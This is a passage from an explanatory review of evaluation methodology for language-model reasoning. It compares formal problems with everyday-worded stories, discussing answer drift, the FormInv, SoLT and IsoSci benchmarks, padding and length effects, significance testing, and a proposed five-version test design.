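|---|---|---|
| World knowledge suggests the answer | People already believe that junk food causes obesity | Congruent, incongruent and nonsense versions |
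| The correct answer (answer drift) | The drone story has "below" instead of "at most" | People translate each story back into symbols |
| The question or answer format | ContextHub's stories end with what "can be determined" | The same question and answer options in every version |
| Length and irrelevant detail | EHOP's traveling salesman stories are longer than the textbook prompts | A formal version padded to the same length |
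| The number of reasoning steps | ContextMATH hides some of the given numbers in small puzzles | Every version states the same numbers |
| The mix of difficulty or correct answers | 1.67% of the Corr2Cause stories are valid, compared with 18.57% of the formal items | A story for every formal item, compared pair by pair |
| Recognition of a known problem | DeepSeek-R1 named the traveling salesman problem less often in stories | New problems, or a familiar one with a changed rule |
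| The habits of the model that wrote the stories | GPT-4 saw the answers while writing the Corr2Cause stories | Several writers, none of whom see the answers |

EHOP already has some of these controls, such as identical instances and answers computed in advance.

### How much answer drift costs

Suppose a share e of the stories have a different correct answer from the one in the key. A solver with accuracy a loses the point whenever it solves one of these stories correctly, so

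score = a(1 − e)

At a = 0.90 and e = 0.05, the score is 0.855. The solver loses 4.5 points with no loss of skill.

The loss is a × e, so better solvers lose more. On the same faulty stories, a solver with 0.50 accuracy loses only 2.5 points. Drift can therefore make it look as if strong models have more trouble with stories than weak ones, which is roughly the pattern in ContextHub.

The formula assumes that every answer to a faulty story is marked wrong. On yes/no questions, a solver that misjudges a faulty story is marked correct by accident, which adds back (1 − a)e, or half a point in this example. A model that recognizes the original problem and recalls its answer is also marked correct.

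Checking a small sample of stories can miss substantial drift. If 5.8% of the stories were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. Ruling out a fault rate above 1% with the same confidence takes a random sample of about 300 stories with no faulty ones.

### FormInv: half the failures in one family disappeared

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, measured the effect of rewording without any everyday content. They took theorems from the library of the proof language Lean, wrote them in English, and had GPT-4o reword each one in up to eight ways. Nine models then judged whether each statement was true. The main test has 50 theorems and 366 statements, and a larger one has 103 theorems. The table gives average failure rates for four of the models on the main test:

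| Family of rewording | Example or description | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definitions | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Mathematical vocabulary | the same statement in another mathematical style | 7.3% |
| Synonyms | an ordinary word replaces another | 5.3% |
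| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
| Quantifiers | a different phrasing of "for every" | 4.0% |
| Notation | n mod n becomes n % n | 4.0% |

Many of the rewordings of connectives were wrong, so models' low scores on them may not mean that connectives are uniquely difficult. For example, one theorem is that a number that divides both m and n also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides the sum of two numbers "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that correctly called this version false were marked wrong.

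In an audit, two annotators found that 7 of 15 connective rewordings claimed too much in this way. Excluding those seven lowered the failure rate from 22.2% to about 11%. GPT-4o had been told to preserve the exact logical content, so that instruction is clearly not enough. Human checking is imperfect too, since the annotators agreed only moderately on the 30 items they examined (Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

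Thomas and Thomas also propose an automatic check, which flags a rewording if at least six of nine models get it wrong after getting the original right. It found all seven faulty connectives. They then ran a four-model version of the check on MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded mathematics problems. The check flagged 4 of 129 groups, and removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

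Only two problems had separated second place from fourth, so that change of rank is smaller than it sounds. The check also can't distinguish a faulty rewording from a difficult one. In one flagged problem, half an hour a day became 30 minutes a day, and the models didn't convert the minutes back into hours, which looks more like a model error than a faulty rewording. Deleting every item that most models fail will shrink the rewording gap whether or not the items are faulty.

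The check misses some errors too. Thomas and Thomas read MathCheck's problems and found four other flawed rewordings that the check hadn't flagged, because the models gave the expected answers anyway. In one of them, "four times as old as" became "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. The check is therefore an easy way to choose which items people should read first, but it can't replace reading them.

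FormInv also measures how often rewording a theorem turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. All the models judged the same 43 theorems correctly in their original wording. DeepSeek V3 misjudged at least one rewording that had passed the audit for 2 of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 18.

This measure counts only losses, since it leaves out theorems that a model got wrong at first and right after rewording. A model that answers partly at random would therefore show losses even if its rewording gap were zero. Thomas and Thomas tested for this by sampling eight answers per item. Nearly all of Claude Haiku's losses were consistent across samples, so chance explains little of its result.

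### SoLT: different words for the same thing

A formal problem uses the same symbol each time it refers to something, while good prose varies its words, so a reader has to notice that "the pupil" is the student from two sentences earlier. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, present SoLT, a benchmark that adds this kind of variation to existing logic problems. A program finds repeated expressions and replaces some of them with synonyms, paraphrases or indirect references. It discards sentences when a measure of text similarity suggests their meaning has changed. The model under test translates each problem into logical symbols, and a solver works out the answer.

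GPT-4's accuracy, averaged over six tasks, fell from 87.7% on the original problems to 57.5% on the varied ones, mainly because it often gave one idea two different symbols. If "student" and "pupil" get different symbols, for example, the solver can't apply a rule about students to a fact about a pupil. When GPT-4 also had to keep a table of expressions that share a symbol, its accuracy on the varied problems rose to 80.9%.

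People had little trouble with the variation. In a test with 200 questions, they got at least 94% right on both versions. (The published totals don't quite add up, but every reading of them gives at least that figure.)

In a smaller test with hand-written changes, pronouns and indirect descriptions lowered GPT-4's accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average. Synonyms lowered it by about 22 points, and changing a word's part of speech or the sentence structure lowered it by between 11 and 13.

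These losses probably overstate the effect on a model that reasons in words, because a solver treats two symbols as unrelated even when a reader would connect them. Some of the translations may not be mistakes, since words with similar meanings aren't always logically equivalent. Still, a fair story should use the same word for the same thing throughout, even if this makes the prose stiff.

### IsoSci: when are two problems the same?

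Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, paired science problems that should have the same solution steps but need different knowledge. They call two problems isomorphic if they meet four conditions:

- They come from different sciences, such as physics and chemistry.
- They have the same type of structure, for example recalling a formula and substituting values.
- Each piece of knowledge in one problem has exactly one counterpart in the other, and swapping the pieces turns one solution into the other.
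- They have no required knowledge in common.

The third condition is useful for everyday versions too, because it covers the whole solution, not just the final answer. The fourth isn't useful here, because a formal problem and its everyday version should both be solvable without outside knowledge.

The third condition is hard to apply strictly. One of the paper's examples pairs calculating the pressure of a gas, which takes multiplication and division, with calculating the acidity of a solution, which takes a square root and a logarithm. Both count as substituting values into a formula, but the acidity calculation is harder.

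The benchmark has 144 pairs. Abdaljalil and colleagues compared models that reason at length with standard ones, including two models that they ran with reasoning on and off. Across five comparisons, they found 69 cases in which reasoning fixed at least one problem in a pair, and in 63 of these it fixed only one. They conclude that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts about a particular science, because better reasoning should have helped with both problems.

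But chance could produce a similar pattern. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 8 problems it had previously failed and failed 9 it had solved. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 21 and 20. Gains and losses this close in number may just be noise. If 8 improvements fall at random among 288 problems, there is about a 10% chance that any two will be in the same pair. Finding that only one problem in a pair improved is therefore weak evidence about what reasoning does.

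One printed pair also contains answer drift. The source problem is about people's oxygen intake, and its answer is a probability of 0.6247. Its partner is about the concentration of a salt solution and has different numbers but the same listed answer. The standard error in the partner problem is 0.042/√36 = 0.007, so the two limits are 2 standard errors below the mean and 1.29 above it, and the correct probability is about 0.878. The pair also fails the fourth condition, because both problems need the same statistics and neither needs any science.

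Three language models had approved this pair after scoring its logic, independence, difficulty and completeness. But the rule for accepting a pair didn't depend on whether the answer was correct, so this pair passed with a mistake that a solver would have caught.

### Extra text and unfinished answers

Irrelevant text can lower a model's score without making the problem harder. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and its reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points. Most everyday stories are far shorter than these passages, but in another test a few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen's reasoning by 18%.

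Padding the formal version of a problem can help measure the effect of length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested small open models that had to find a fact in a long text. Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy for most of them, but accuracy collapsed when the filler contained statements that contradicted the fact. On a separate test of general knowledge, padding with blank space lowered one model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. The padding should therefore be ordinary sentences unrelated to the problem.

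Neutral padding doesn't control for details that a solver could mistake for part of the problem, such as a drone's battery capacity. The simplest solution is to leave such details out of the stories.

All versions also need the same generous limit on answer length. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%. If stories take more reasoning than formal problems, a tight limit will lower the story scores more. Testers should report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. In the IsoSci study, 23% of the responses were unusable, mostly because they reached the length limit.

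### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a model answers 30 problems in both versions, solving 3 of them only in the formal version and 1 only as a story. Its score is then 2 problems, or 6.7 percentage points, lower on the stories. GPT-5 lost the same amount on the 2024 AIME scenarios.

McNemar's test uses only the 4 problems whose result changed and treats each as a coin toss. Four tosses have 16 possible outcomes, of which 1 has no gains and 4 have exactly one gain. Doubling the total includes splits that are just as uneven in the other direction:

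p = 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.63

A split at least this uneven would occur 63% of the time by chance. With 8 problems lost and 1 gained, there are 512 possible outcomes, so p = 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If fewer than 6 problems change, the test can't reach that threshold, because even 5 lost and none gained gives p = 0.06.

A high p-value doesn't show that the wording had no effect, since 30 problems are too few to detect most effects. If 15% of problems change their result and the true gap is 5 points, you need about 460 problems for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

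Error bars can also mislead on small question sets. The usual formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation only for large samples. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which are more reliable for small samples, or Bayesian methods.

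Running each problem several times reduces the variance of a score, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Sampling four answers per question halves the variance, but even unlimited answers can't remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

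### Why one story per problem isn't enough

With only one story, a tester can't separate the effect of everyday wording from that story's quirks. For example, a tester can learn little about everyday wording in general from GPT-4o's crashes on one EHOP coloring story. Using three or more stories per problem would show whether the score gap persists across settings. But if every problem uses the same three settings, adding problems doesn't make those settings more representative.

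Three stories for each of 30 problems don't count as 90 independent tests, because a hard problem is likely to be hard in all three stories. In Miller's examples from reading and mathematics tests, error bars that accounted for related questions were up to three times as wide as ordinary ones. The easiest solution is to average the results of each problem's stories, subtract that average from the formal result, and analyze the 30 differences. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, can account for related items by resampling whole groups of them.

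The stories should also come from more than one writer. *Silencer* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on tests they wrote themselves. Abdaljalil and colleagues avoided this bias by leaving all of Anthropic's models out of their comparison, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the partner problems.

### A design for a fair comparison

A tester could start with a few hundred logical structures and write each one in five versions. Here is the rule about rain and snow again:

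| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Formal | If P or Q, then R. R is false. Is Q true? |
| Padded formal | The same text, with neutral sentences added to match the stories' length |
| Congruent | If it rained or snowed overnight, the street is wet. The street is not wet. Did it snow overnight? |
| Incongruent | If it rained overnight or the sun rose this morning, the street is wet. The street is not wet. Did the sun rise this morning? |
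| Nonsense | If it glorped or snibbed overnight, the dreet is vust. The dreet is not vust. Did it snib overnight? |

The correct answer is no in every version, although anyone would say that the sun rose. The stories use "not wet" instead of "dry" so that the solver doesn't have to connect two different words. In a real test, the stories would be longer, and each structure would need several of each kind.

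The procedure would be:

1. A program generates the structures, and a solver computes the answers. The set should have equal numbers of yes, no and "can't tell" answers, so that a habit of answering no doesn't look like good reasoning.
2. Several people or models write the stories without seeing the answers.
3. Two people who haven't seen the original translate each story back into symbols, working separately. A solver checks that both translations are logically equivalent to the original. If a story fails, the writer fixes it, or the tester drops that structure from all five versions. This happens before any model takes the test.
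4. Every version has the same instruction to treat the statements as true, the same type of question, the same answer options and the same generous token limit.
5. The tester decides in advance which versions to compare, since five versions make ten possible pairs and one of them may differ by chance.

The scores below are invented to show what each comparison would measure:

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it would show |
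|---|---|---|
| Formal minus padded formal | 90 − 88 = 2 | The cost of extra text |
| Padded formal minus nonsense | 88 − 80 = 8 | The cost of replacing symbols with sentences full of unfamiliar words |
| Average of congruent and incongruent, minus nonsense | 84 − 80 = 4 | The benefit of meaningful words, if the effects of belief cancel out |
| Congruent minus incongruent | 92 − 76 = 16 | How strongly beliefs affect the answers |
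| Padded formal minus the average of congruent and incongruent | 88 − 84 = 4 | The rewording gap that remains after allowing for length and belief |

A tester with only the formal and congruent versions would have concluded that stories raise scores by 2 points. They would have missed that the everyday wording lowers scores by 4 points and that the model's answers depend heavily on believability.

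Problems with numerical answers usually don't need congruent and incongruent versions, because a model can rarely guess the right number from world knowledge. An ordinary story and a nonsense one would be enough. For well-known textbook problems, the tester should add formal and everyday versions with a changed rule, as in EHOP. If changing the rule lowers the score much more on the formal version than on the everyday one, the model is probably applying a remembered method to the textbook wording.
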